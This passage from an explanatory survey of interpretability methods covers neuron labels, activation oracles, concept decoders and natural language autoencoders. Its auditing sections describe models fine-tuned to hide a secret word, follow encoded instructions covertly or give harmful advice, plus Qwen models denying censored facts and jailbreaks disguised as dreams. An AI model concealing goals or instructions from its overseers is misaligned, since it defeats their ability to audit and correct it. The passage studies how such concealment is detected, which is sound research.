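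Their other results are harder to get with a label that is too broad. In one test, they silenced a neuron, which makes the model's predictions worse, and then replaced the missing activations with ones simulated from the description. Where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement could repair. In another test, a model used the descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. If a neuron responded to golden retrievers but its label was only "dogs", the model might never write about golden retrievers. But a description that missed a neuron's second, rarer function would still pass this test if it got the main function right.

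Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, do without example texts once training is over. They argue that summaries of activating texts describe what the examples have in common, which may differ from what the feature represents. Their system takes the feature's direction v from the SAE's dictionary and adds it to a language model's activations at several positions of a fixed prompt:

h′ = h + αn v/‖v‖

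Here h is the original activation, n is the average length of the activations at those positions, and α, normally 0.2, sets the strength. The model then writes a few words naming the concept. This verbalizer receives a fixed direction that isn't tied to a particular input, unlike those that read a single activation.

Without training, a model can rarely describe an injected feature correctly. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the layers after the point of injection on up to 48,000 features with labels from Neuronpedia, keeping only labels that another model judged specific and well supported. They then used a judge model to check whether the system's labels for new features agreed with Neuronpedia's. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, agreement rose from 1.6% to 52.3% on features that met the same standard as the training data, and from 1.2% to 56.1% on features that met a stricter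 one. It reached 80.5% on a smaller set of features that the SAE's training had prioritised. Training on only 1,500 examples produced 36.4% agreement on the first set, which suggests that the model already had much of the ability and mainly needed to learn the task. Agreement was lower for smaller models. It was also lower when features were injected at later layers, perhaps because the model had less computation left to turn the direction into words.

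Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with existing labels is not the same as accuracy. Neuronpedia labeled one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while their system wrote "forever". The feature consistently responded most strongly to the word "forever", so the disagreement counted against what was probably the better label. But they selected this example to show differences. The system also learned from labels that models had inferred from activating texts, so it may well have learned the typical mistakes in those labels.

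Combining features gives more persuasive evidence that the system reads the direction. When Meng and colleagues injected a feature for river names together with one for overflowing, the system wrote "river overflow". When they combined "love and enthusiasm" with "coffee and its contexts", it wrote "love of coffee".

Their examples also show that short labels may not distinguish between features. The system called one feature "lessons learned" and another "lessons", although the two directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.09. The SAE presumably separates them because they respond to different things, but the labels don't explain the difference. McCann (2026) calls this problem descriptive collision. Detection against random text won't reveal it, because both labels can pass.

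### When a good label misleads

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) tests each GPT-2 XL label as a claim that the neuron fires on the texts that fit the label and on no others, and separately as a claim that the neuron carries this concept in the model's computation. Even the highest-confidence labels had high error rates, and interventions on the neurons showed little or no causal effect of the kind the labels implied. The high error rates are the more damaging result. GPT-4 wrote the labels from activating texts and made no explicit claim about effects, so failure on the causal test may only mean that people were reading too much into the labels.

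One problem is that the images that activate a neuron most are a small and unusual sample. Oikarinen and Weng silenced each neuron in ResNet-50, an image classifier, in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on every image in a standard test set. The 0.2% of images that activate a neuron most account for about 1.5% of its total effect, so they matter far more than average images, but the remaining images account for more than 98%. The 15 images that MILAN examines account for about 0.26%, and the top 10% of all images account for less than a third.

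Labelling neurons from their strongest activations may be less of a problem in language models. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons in their Qwen model exert most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert blocks raised its loss by only 2.9%. Still, in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's activations cover 600 million tokens, and a labeller who has read twenty excerpts has seen almost none of them.

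The choice of corpus can also change the label. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences that most activated a given neuron in each of several datasets. The sentences from one dataset often shared an obvious pattern, but those from another shared a different, equally obvious one. An analyst with only one of these datasets would have written a confident label and found plenty of support for it in held-out sentences from the same source.

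Labels derived from ordinary web text are not guaranteed to be accurate on unusual inputs, and this matters most for safety research. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response to the recent work on neurons, notes that researchers wanted to explain models partly to anticipate harmful behaviour before it appears in use. Such behaviour is likely to involve unusual inputs.

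A label can even be accurate when the network has learned nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and had Llama-3.1 70B label the features. They report that the labels scored about as well as those for trained transformers. A random network still converts different words into different vectors, so an SAE can find a direction that responds to "river", and the label "the word river" will be correct. Good label scores are therefore no evidence of learned concepts unless they clearly beat the scores from a random network, though this result doesn't show that the labels for trained networks are false. Hewitt and Liang made the same kind of comparison for probes when they subtracted the accuracy on random tags.

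### Longer descriptions

One response to these failures is to stop expecting a single phrase to do all the work. Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. The golden retriever neuron might become

8 × "golden retriever" + 2 × "dog"

The predicted activation would then be 10 for a picture of a golden retriever and 2 for a picture of a poodle. They use an image-and-text model to estimate the probability that each concept appears in each picture, then fit the weights to the neuron's activations on all the pictures, including those where it responds weakly. They keep at most ten concepts.

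This revealed roles that don't show up in the top images. One neuron in ResNet-50 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced neurons' real activations with predicted ones and measured how much the network's output changed. Their explanations scored more than three times as high on this test as those from earlier methods. However, the method returns to a fixed list of concepts and can only give weights to concepts on that list.

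Other methods keep the open vocabulary and write several labels for each feature or neuron. PRISM (Kopf and colleagues, 2025) gives a feature more than one description and uses the similarity between the descriptions to judge how mixed the feature's meanings are. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several cooperating agents to separate a neuron's meanings and revises each explanation after checking it against the activations. In three open language models, its explanations correlated better with the actual activations than labels written in a single pass.

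Some of this improvement is almost automatic, because each added label may cover more of the texts on which the neuron fires. A description with fifty labels would have high recall for nearly any neuron, but it would be useless. Longer descriptions are worthwhile only if they also remain precise on new texts.

### Does a component have one short description?

Cammarata thinks most neurons have a single coherent meaning, provided one understands how they developed. During training, a neuron picks up patterns next to the ones it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic. Cammarata calls this process recursive generalization and thinks it explains most of the remaining apparent mixtures. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about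 7% of neuron poles had two related jobs, and only 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

The comparison with the 1.7% of 2023 is striking but hard to interpret, because the models, the tools and the standard of success have all changed. Cammarata's work on image models is better controlled. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data. This is good evidence that at least some of the difficulty came from the design of that network rather than from a general need to pack unrelated concepts together. However, what counts as easy to interpret is a matter of judgement, and an image classifier is much simpler than a chatbot.

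Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. So the label "cars" could be right for a neuron in a small model but far too broad for one in a larger model.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a single concept. Snow and dog-like animals seem unrelated, but huskies connect them, and a determined reader can find a link between almost any two topics. Counting the topics a neuron responds to is therefore a weak test of whether it is interpretable. A better test is whether its description can be used to predict which new texts will activate it, because a link invented afterwards won't help with that.

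Shone and Dunlap avoid part of this problem by describing what a neuron adds to the residual stream. The output of the neuron that adds "John" is easy to describe, whether or not the contexts where it fires, such as password crackers and Gospels, have anything in common. They also find that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so a description of the output doesn't depend much on the neuron's layer. However, a description of the output leaves out when the neuron fires, and describing that for the "John" neuron still takes at least two entries.

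Descriptions that are incomplete in this way can still be useful for search. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons to detect harmful text based on their automated descriptions, the passages that activated them most, and what they add to the output. Without any labelled examples, these neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

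## How can a language model answer questions about another model's activations?

Researchers can insert an activation from the target model into the prompt of a copy of that model and have the copy write about it. This is possible because the vectors in the copy's residual stream have the same length as the activation. The result differs from a label for a neuron or feature, which summarises many texts on which it fires, because an activation comes from a single point in one text.

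Researchers first run the target model on a text and save its activation at one layer and token. Then they write a prompt for the second model that includes a placeholder token, such as a question mark, but not the original text. For the warfarin message, the prompt might be "? Which medicines does this person's father take?" While the second model processes this prompt, they replace its own vector at the placeholder with the saved activation, or add the activation to it. The second model's attention blocks can then carry information from that position to later tokens, as they would from a word, and the model writes its answer.

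### Untrained readers

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two early versions from 2024, leave the second model unchanged. With Patchscopes, a researcher might write a prompt that briefly describes a few people and countries and ends with the placeholder. The natural continuation is then a description of whatever the activation represents. SelfIE has the model summarise the placeholder as if it were a message.

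These methods need no training data, but they are unreliable. A model's early layers normally process word vectors, and a vector from the middle of a network can be very different from these. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes such inputs as outside the range the model has learned to handle.

The wording of the prompt can determine whether the method works at all. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) inserted activations from scientific documents into a small Qwen model. When the prompt asked for the document's topic in one sentence, the model replied that the document was empty. When the prompt instead introduced a scientific abstract, the model's continuation carried some information about the topic, though 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition. The paper averaged the activations over each document, which probably made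 them harder to decode. Still, the first reply would have badly misled anyone who took it as evidence about the activation.

### Training on conversations with a hidden instruction

*LatentQA* trains the second model, which it calls a decoder. Training requires activations paired with correct answers, but nobody can write those answers by looking at the activations. *LatentQA* therefore builds conversations around a known instruction.

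Suppose the instruction, or control prompt, is "Talk like a pirate", and the user asks for a pasta recipe. A separate language model that can read the instruction writes questions and answers about the assistant, such as "How will the assistant speak?" with the answer "Like a pirate". The researchers run the target model on the conversation and pair its activations with these questions and answers. The dataset has 16,732 examples.

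If the decoder received the activations at the instruction's tokens, it could just recover the words "like a pirate". In some examples, the researchers therefore give it only the activations from later tokens. The target model's attention blocks carry some information about the instruction forward to those tokens, so the decoder may still be able to answer.

The decoder starts as a copy of the target model. Given the activations h and a question q, fine-tuning minimises

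−ln p(a | q, h)

where a is the correct answer, so the decoder learns to make that answer more probable. The target model does not change.

*LatentQA* reports better results than earlier probing methods at uncovering hidden system prompts and extracting facts about how things are related. Researchers can also use the decoder to steer the target model. They choose a question and the answer they want, then adjust the target model to make the decoder more likely to give that answer. This worked for behaviours that were not in the training data, which is decent evidence that the decoder depends on directions the target model uses. However, the results may be hard to repeat, since *Doc2LoRA* reports a failed attempt to reproduce the method from the released code and checkpoint.

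The training answers may also be wrong about the activation, because they describe the instruction and nobody has checked that the activation still contains that information. If it doesn't, training rewards the decoder for guessing well.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) argue in *Activation Oracles* that such decoders had been trained and tested only on narrow tasks. They wanted one model that could answer almost any question about one or many activations from various layers, and they call it an activation oracle (AO).

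The oracle's prompt gives the layer number, a placeholder for each activation, and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the vector r at each placeholder becomes

r′ = r + ‖r‖ h/‖h‖

where h is the activation from the target model and the double bars stand for a vector's length. If r is (3, 4), its length is 5. If h is (0, 20), dividing it by its length gives (0, 1), so r′ is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). An h of (0, 2) would give exactly the same result. The oracle therefore receives the direction of the activation but not its length. This makes vectors from different sources comparable, at the cost of any information that the length contained. Karvonen and colleagues add the activation instead of replacing r because replacement at this layer made the vectors grow about 100,000-fold during training.

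They trained on about a million examples.

| Training data | Examples | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a hidden instruction, from *LatentQA* | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? |
| Seven classification datasets | 336,000 | Is this statement true? |
| Web pages and chats | 600,000 | Which ten tokens came before this? |

The web pages and chats need no labels, because the answers come from the text. The tokens the oracle must predict never overlap with those that produced the activations, so it can't succeed by decoding each activation into its own token. Training an oracle for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took only about ten hours on one graphics processor.

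Training on more varied data improved the oracles. Karvonen and colleagues added the three datasets one at a time and tested the oracles on twelve combinations of model and test. Oracles trained on all three datasets scored best in ten of the twelve, but they had also seen more examples. To control for this, a comparison on Qwen3-8B held the total at 400,000 examples. A mixture with 60% text prediction did better on most tests than one with only hidden instructions and classification, even though it contained far fewer ordinary questions and answers. Training on the full million examples did better still.

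However, the 600,000 text-prediction examples also train the oracle to reconstruct nearby text, and it can often answer a question from the reconstructed text alone. This is called text inversion, and it makes many of the oracle's successes hard to interpret.

### Hidden words, facts and training

Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested the oracles on models that had learned information in fine-tuning that was not in the prompt. They trained each oracle only on activations from the original model, then applied it to the fine-tuned versions.

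The best-known test uses 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The researchers told the model to reveal the word, and it refused. They then asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?"

| What fine-tuning added | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word | 21% correct | 4% for the best earlier interpretability method |
| A habit of following encoded instructions and hiding them | 59% correct | 52% for the best earlier interpretability method |
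| Facts about fictional people | about 14% correct in open models | about 5% without oracle training |
| Risky or harmful advice in one field | about 2 out of 5 | about 2 out of 5 for a method that needs tuning |

The secret-word results are convincing evidence that an oracle can do more than text inversion, because the word isn't in the text. But the oracle was right only 21% of the time. The result also depends heavily on settings, such as which layer the activations come from. Karvonen and colleagues found that activations from halfway through the network worked better for secrets than those from three quarters of the way through. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found the opposite for the larger Qwen3.6-27B, where accuracy was 6% at the halfway point and 41% at three quarters. They could choose the better layer because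 they knew the secret words, but a real auditor would not know them.

For the facts, Karvonen and colleagues invented 100 people and randomly assigned their tastes and nationalities, so that a name gives no clue. The target model read only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", and the oracle had to name her favourite sport. The oracle may not be the only cause of the low accuracy. The fine-tuned target models correctly answered more than 80% of open questions about these people but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, barely above chance. A model may also have little need to retrieve someone's favourite sport when it reads only their name. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but training it on more varied data made no clear difference.

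In the last test, the target models had learned to give bad advice on finance, medicine or extreme sports. The oracle received the difference between the activations of the fine-tuned and original models on a harmless request for a joke. An auditing agent then used the oracle's answers to work out what the training had been about. A score of 2 means the agent identified the field but did not recognize that the advice was bad. Most of these models behaved normally outside their field, so there may have been little more to find.

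### An oracle with a blind spot

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that an oracle trained on activations from a secret-keeping model can be much worse at reading the secret than one trained on the original model. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained an oracle on each. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on models with the same secret.

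These figures are much higher than the 21% in the earlier test, but the activations came from the model's replies, some of which contained hints that an oracle could sometimes have used to work out the word. The hints don't explain the blind spot, however, because all the oracles read the same activations.

A probe could still detect the word inside the oracles that failed to name it. The probability of the correct word recovered the most when Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23. Plausibly, the oracle learned to ignore "leaf" because the word was present throughout training but was almost never the right answer. That would be a serious problem for audits, because a concealed goal might also affect many activations without appearing in the training answers. So far the evidence comes from one base model and five words.

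### Harder tests

In 2026, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested released oracles for Qwen3 models on tasks closer to safety researchers' concerns. About half of the free-text answers were too vague to check. An answer might describe the model as working through cases in a logic puzzle without identifying what the model was unsure about.

One of their tests controls for text inversion especially well. They gave the target model problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They took activations from neutral phrases that the model wrote in both situations, such as "That means we only need to". Because the words were the same, only the earlier context could make the activations differ. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified the missing fact, and 59% of the time it reported missing information when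 nothing was missing. However, the target model may not have detected the gap either, in which case its activations would have contained no information about it.

They also asked why a model was about to backtrack, or abandon its line of reasoning, often after writing "Wait". About 10% of the oracle's answers were both correct and specific, and about 5% remained after excluding those that a language model could have given from the preceding text. The researchers then edited the earlier reasoning without changing the tokens whose activations they read. In one case, they replaced the model's use of an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391 with a check of the last digit. The oracle's answer changed from algebra to digits, but "units digit" appeared immediately before the tokens being read. In 15 edited examples, every correct change repeated a keyword from that position.

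The oracle added little when it was used to study political censorship in Qwen models, which have learned facts about topics such as the Tiananmen Square massacre that they deny or refuse to discuss. The oracle's output did state that the model was hiding information, but an ordinary copy of Qwen that was given the conversation did about as well. The oracle is itself a fine-tuned Qwen model that has learned the same facts, and it sometimes revealed more when it received no activations at all, apparently because its fine-tuning had loosened the censorship.

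The oracles did better on narrower tasks. Given four possible descriptions of a change in reasoning, an oracle chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a model that saw only the same few tokens. The test had 15 questions, so the difference was three answers. The steering result is more persuasive. The researchers added a weak "pirate" direction to the target model, which left its text nearly unchanged. The oracle detected the change, while a language model that read the text did not.

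### Better training questions

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues blame some of these failures on the questions from *LatentQA* in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). They argue that many of the answers are hard to retrieve from the activations, so training may encourage vagueness and guessing. The questions are also about a prompt that somebody else wrote, not the target model's own reasoning.

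They replaced them with questions about on-policy text, meaning text the target model itself wrote. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a piece of the target model's written reasoning in two, then writes a question about the second part that should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausible to answer from its activations. For example, the first part might set up an equation, and the question might be which method the model will try next. This discourages text inversion but doesn't rule it out, since a good reader can often guess how an argument will continue.

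The other changes were to use on-policy text for the prediction task as well, to supply activations from five neighbouring layers, and to double the strength of the injection:

r′ = r + 2‖r‖ h/‖h‖

Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of eleven tests, to measure the effect. One supplies activations from the same tokens in different contexts and checks whether the answers differ, much like the test with missing facts. Others require the answer to name a secret word, the next step in the reasoning or the numbers in a calculation.

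The original recipe scored 0.244 and the new one 0.435, on a scale where guessing scores 0. The new questions alone raised the score to 0.310, while on-policy text for the prediction task alone raised it to 0.274. The score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, and the score for specific answers from 0.076 to 0.205. Bauer and colleagues call the gain in capability marginal but the gain in usability substantial, which seems fair. They also warn that the language models grading open-ended answers are noisy.

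Bauer and colleagues found that some of the poor results came from giving the oracle too few activations. On the backtracking task, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with fifty. With fifty, it also beat a copy of the target model that answered from the full text. This doesn't establish whether the oracle had access to anything beyond the text. In one run, a text-only model trained on the same task performed similarly, but Bauer and colleagues don't consider that run strong evidence.

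### When the question suggests the answer

Most of what a language model writes depends on the words in front of it, and for an oracle these include the question. The log-probability of an answer a can be split into two parts:

ln p(a | q, h) = ln p(a | q) + [ln p(a | q, h) − ln p(a | q)]

The first part is how likely the oracle is to find the answer from the question alone. The part in brackets is the difference the activation makes. A reader sees only the final answer and can't tell which part produced it.

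Suppose an oracle is asked "Is this reply sycophantic?", and its score is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". Suppose also that the question alone gives a score of −4, which strongly favors "No". If a sycophantic reply adds 2 and an honest one subtracts 1, the scores are −2 and −5. The oracle answers "No" both times, so its accuracy on a balanced test is 50%. But the sycophantic reply always scores higher, so the AUROC is 1.

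Something like this seems to have happened with the Qwen oracles, which often answer "No" regardless of the question. On one sycophancy test, Bauer and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83. They think this bias explains much of the poor performance Jakkli and colleagues reported on such tasks. The AUROC also changed much less with the wording of the question than the accuracy did.

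An open question such as "What is the secret word in this text?" can also mislead because it presupposes that there is one, and Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty. When Torrielli and colleagues repeated the secret-word test with four oracles, almost every wrong answer was either blank or a word outside the list of 20 secrets. Common wrong words were "secret", "password" and "yes", and the oracle had often copied the word from the question.

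When they made the oracles choose among the 20 candidates, accuracy rose considerably.

| Oracle | Free answer | Choice among 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

Guessing would give 5%, so the oracles had extracted more information from the activations than their free-form answers showed. But choosing among candidates limits the answers to a fixed list, which an auditor looking for an unknown goal doesn't have.

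Asking the oracle how confident it is doesn't help identify correct answers. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B replied "100" almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B stated higher confidence on average when it was wrong. Repeating the question is more useful. Bauer and colleagues collected ten answers for each secret word and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases, of which 94.3% were correct, compared with 46.6% before filtering. A strongly suggestive question could still produce ten identical wrong answers, so it also makes sense to ask the same question without an activation, or with one from a model that has no secret.

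### Tracing an answer to a list of concepts

An oracle's answer also comes without any indication of what in the activation led to it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, address this by forcing all the information through a short list. Their system has an encoder, which selects concepts from the activation, and a decoder, which uses them to answer a question. For an activation h, the encoder computes

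h′ = E · TopK(Wh + b)

Here W contains 32,768 concept directions, and Wh + b scores how strongly each is present. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. E turns the result back into a vector, which the decoder receives in place of the activation. The question isn't an input to the encoder, so it can't influence which concepts the encoder selects.

Huang and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder together on unlabelled web text, split into passages of 48 tokens. The target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, processes the first 32 tokens. The encoder takes the activations from the last 16 of those, and the decoder has to predict the final 16 tokens of the passage. The researchers then fine-tuned the decoder on questions about the target model's assumptions about its user, and used a separate automated method to label the concepts.

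The short list reduces accuracy somewhat. Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions. On one type, the decoder named the harmful request more than three times as often when the bottleneck was removed. On another, which disguises the request as a dream, the decoder with the bottleneck succeeded half the time, while all the other methods stayed below 30%. The requests are in the prompts, so text inversion could explain these successes. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the question and reported the best result for each method and jailbreak.

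The list is most useful for checking surprising answers. Llama usually cites the user's safety when it refuses a harmful request. But when asked whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts and responsibility. This is evidence that the activations contained something related to law, but not that it caused the refusal. The label also mentions full stops and references to future events, so the concept may well be active on many unrelated texts. The question is also likely to steer the decoder toward an answer about self-protection, because it offers only "the user" or "itself" as options.

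A mistake in arithmetic provides better evidence. Llama often answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When Huang and colleagues asked which concepts other than numbers the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of cases, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90%. As a date, 9.11 comes after 9.9. In 2024, a team that included several of the same researchers found that suppressing Llama's date-related neurons corrects the error. This intervention also supports the claim that the concept affects the model's answer.

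## How can a model learn to describe activations when no correct descriptions exist?

Activation oracles can learn only from questions whose answers researchers already know, because nobody can read the answers off an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this the main weakness of supervised methods. Such questions cover a narrow range of cases, and researchers have to hope that the oracle's ability extends to others. An auditor would want to find a model's unstated plan or mistaken belief about the user, but these usually fall outside that range.

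Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), introduced in May 2026, score descriptions without needing correct ones to compare them with. One model describes an activation, another tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and the distance between the original and the copy gives the score. Similarly, if someone described a painting over the telephone and a listener tried to repaint it, a judge could tell whether the description was detailed enough by comparing the two paintings. Chalnev independently developed a very similar method.

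### The round trip

Both models start as copies of the target model, which stays unchanged. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a few snippets of text about a vector. The researchers rescale the activation h to a fixed length and insert it at a placeholder token in this prompt, and the verbalizer then writes a description z. In the open models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released, the inserted vector is much longer than an ordinary token's vector. The researchers suspect that the extra length helps the vector pass through the early layers without much change, until it reaches layers that can interpret it.

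The reconstructor receives only the description as input. It is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer h came from, so it has twenty layers for an activation from layer 20. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, the reconstructor's own activation at that layer represents a prompt containing the description, so it can't serve directly as the reconstruction. A learned linear transformation converts it into the reconstruction ĥ.

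Training minimises the average of the squared error

‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the coordinates. If h is (0.6, 0.8) and ĥ is (0.8, 0.6), the error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Both vectors in this example have length 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to that length, so an NLA, like an activation oracle, loses any information that the original length contained.

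The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression, with small changes to its weights that reduce the error, because each description comes with a correct output, the activation h. The verbalizer has no correct output to imitate, and its words are discrete choices, so one can't adjust a word slightly and calculate how the error changes. It therefore learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that increases as the error decreases.

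For the open models, this means sampling several descriptions of the same activation and comparing their errors. Suppose four descriptions of the warfarin activation lead to errors of 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10. Training makes the description with an error of 0.10 more likely and the one with an error of 0.30 less likely. If the better description mentioned a blood thinner and the worse one only "a medical question", the verbalizer would gradually learn to mention the blood thinner. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) uses eight descriptions for each of 256 activations at every step, for 500 steps.

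### Starting from guesses

Two untrained copies of the target model make a poor starting point. The verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer vector in place of a word. In some early runs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the text degenerated into garbled strings even as reconstruction improved. The reconstructor had apparently learned to use these strings, which shows that the reconstruction objective doesn't require descriptions to be readable.

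They therefore begin with supervised training, called a warm start. They cut passages of text at random points and record the target model's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 then reads each passage and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. In their example, a passage about arrests at the Korean court in 1519 breaks off in the middle of the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Claude notes that the dynasty's name is incomplete, that an account of a cabinet meeting should follow, and that the passage is written in the style of a formal chronicle. The verbalizer learns to produce such a list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list.

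Claude never sees the activation, so its lists are guesses about what a model might be thinking. The warm start gives the two models a common language, but it doesn't solve the problem of missing descriptions. Reinforcement learning can then change what the models express in that language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the guesses introduce biases, which they did not study carefully. To limit these biases, they mostly used ordinary text, where Claude doesn't have to imagine the thoughts of an assistant. The descriptions keep Claude's style of short paragraphs with bold headings through the rest of training.

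A penalty then discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from this starting point. It is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for the choice of a single token is

Σ p ln(p/q)

where q is a token's probability after the warm start, p is its current probability, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose that "rabbit" and "hare" were equally likely after the warm start and that training changes this to 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. If training instead gave a probability of 90% to a nonsense token that started at 0.01%, the divergence would be about 8. The verbalizer can still adopt the nonsense token, but only if it improves reconstruction a great deal.

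The penalty discourages text that the reconstructor can use but people can't understand, without ruling it out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* overstates the effect by saying that the penalty prevents such text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it a partial mitigation. Writing quality still declined steadily during training, which isn't surprising because no part of the reward depends on good writing.

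### How much survives the round trip

An error of 0.15 means little by itself, because activations from similar texts may differ only slightly from one another. Researchers therefore report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

E is the average over many activations, and h̄ is the average activation. The denominator is the variance, which is the error of a reconstructor that ignores the description and always returns h̄. If the average error is 0.15 and the variance is 0.5, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. When an activation and its reconstruction both have length 1, an error of 0.15 means the angle between them is about 22 degrees.

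The same error would give an FVE of only 0.25 on activations with a variance of 0.2. FVE scores are therefore hard to compare across models or collections of text.

After the warm start, the FVE was typically between 0.3 and 0.4. By the end of training, the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raises the FVE by about the same amount. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by ceselder, reports a similar increase, from 0.53 to about 0.78 over 800 steps of reinforcement learning.

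### Do the descriptions become more informative?

A higher FVE shows that the reconstructor can recover more of the activation from the text, but a human reader may not learn more from it. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tasks in which they knew something the activation should contain, and checked whether the descriptions revealed it. In one test, which Bazzani and Mossing describe, the target model reads roughly 30 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square marking one option. The square marks either the correct option every time or an incorrect option every time, and the description should reveal which.

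Performance on all five tasks improved during training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but some of the gains were small. On a classification task, the score for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%, so most of the ability was already there after the warm start. The NLA for Opus 4.6 did best on four of the five tasks despite having the lowest FVE, though the three target models differ too much for a fair comparison.

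These results are good evidence that training for reconstruction can make descriptions more useful, but they do not show that the descriptions contain anything a reader of the original text would not notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably score highly on every task.

Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that the target model, Qwen3-8B, fails to report when asked. They chose the age group of a blogger, the period in which a book was written and the native language of an essay's author, and removed texts that gave the answer away. With almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from the NLA's descriptions than from the text itself. The texts must still have contained the information, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone. The NLA seems to have brought out knowledge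 that Qwen has but can't easily put into an answer.

They also found that longer training doesn't always help. All of their evaluations improved considerably in the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, but afterwards some stayed flat or declined while reconstruction kept improving. Descriptions became better at revealing hidden words and concepts that the researchers had added to the activations, but worse at indicating when a book was written and at naming the method behind an answer to a math problem.

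Useful information may be missing from an NLA's description because the description has room for only a limited number of tokens, and "uses the quadratic formula" may help less in rebuilding the activation than the exact wording of the last line. Bazzani and Mossing also suggest that the activation may not contain the information, or that the verbalizer may not yet have learned to express it.

A standard NLA is also limited to reading a single layer. In six models with secret words, Bazzani and Mossing found that the word was easier to recover from an earlier layer than from the layer they had trained the NLA on. They gave a new verbalizer the activations from 28 layers at once, while the reconstructor still rebuilt only one. This improved its recovery of the secret words and did no clear harm elsewhere. They also gave the verbalizer a summary of activations at earlier tokens, which helped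 it identify the period of a book. Finally, they added a short last phase of training that rewarded true claims about the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the verbalizer learns a more general skill by fine-tuning verbalizers from several stages of training to answer questions, using the data from *LatentQA*. All of them did better than a copy of Opus 4.6 with no earlier practice on activations. But a verbalizer with only the warm start sometimes did better than one with reinforcement learning, and models that had only learned to reproduce the preceding tokens often did about as well. Practice at reading activations evidently transfers to other tasks, but the reconstruction objective may not be the main reason.

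### Looking for a hidden code

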